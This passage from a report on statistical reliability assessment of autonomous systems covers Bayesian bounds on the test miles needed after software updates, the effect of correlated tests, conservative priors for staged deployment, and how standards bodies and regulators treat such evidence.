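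The method can also handle a new software version if the tester has some confidence that it is no worse than the old one. If the old version has completed its 69 million miles and the tester has complete confidence, the new version needs no further testing. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and with 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which includes conservative Bayesian inference among its model arguments, requires all the test miles to come from the same version.

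These calculations treat runs as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if the tester has some doubt about independence, confidence in the bound first rises and then falls as successes accumulate without a failure. A very long series of successes could also mean that successes come in clusters, in which case the runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs. A few scattered failures can increase confidence because they are evidence against clustering.

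Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. Their formula gives a lower bound on the probability that the software gets through its next m runs without failing. When m equals the number of clean runs so far, this probability is at least 97% if the tester was 90% confident at the start that the failure probability is negligible over the whole period. With 50% prior confidence it is at least 83%, and with 10% at least 48%. These figures don't depend on the length of the period, so a developer could use them to expand a deployment in stages, starting long before the agent has completed 1/p runs.

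### Standards and regulators

Some safety standards already provide for statistical evidence from operation. Zhao and colleagues cite the "proven in use" arguments in IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and EN 50129, which covers railway signalling. An estimate from splitting or importance sampling is a different kind of evidence, because an assessor has to judge the simulator, the operating distribution and the sampler as well as the count of failures.

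DNV, which has a commercial interest because it sells assurance, argues that such an estimate is still valuable if its assumptions are explicit and open to challenge within a broader case for the system's safety. The certificate would then state that the failure probability is below some bound if those assumptions hold.

The US federal road-safety regulator requires companies to report crashes of driverless cars but, as IIHS points out, not the miles the cars drive. The regulator therefore can't use those reports alone to check a developer's estimate of how often even a common type of crash happens.
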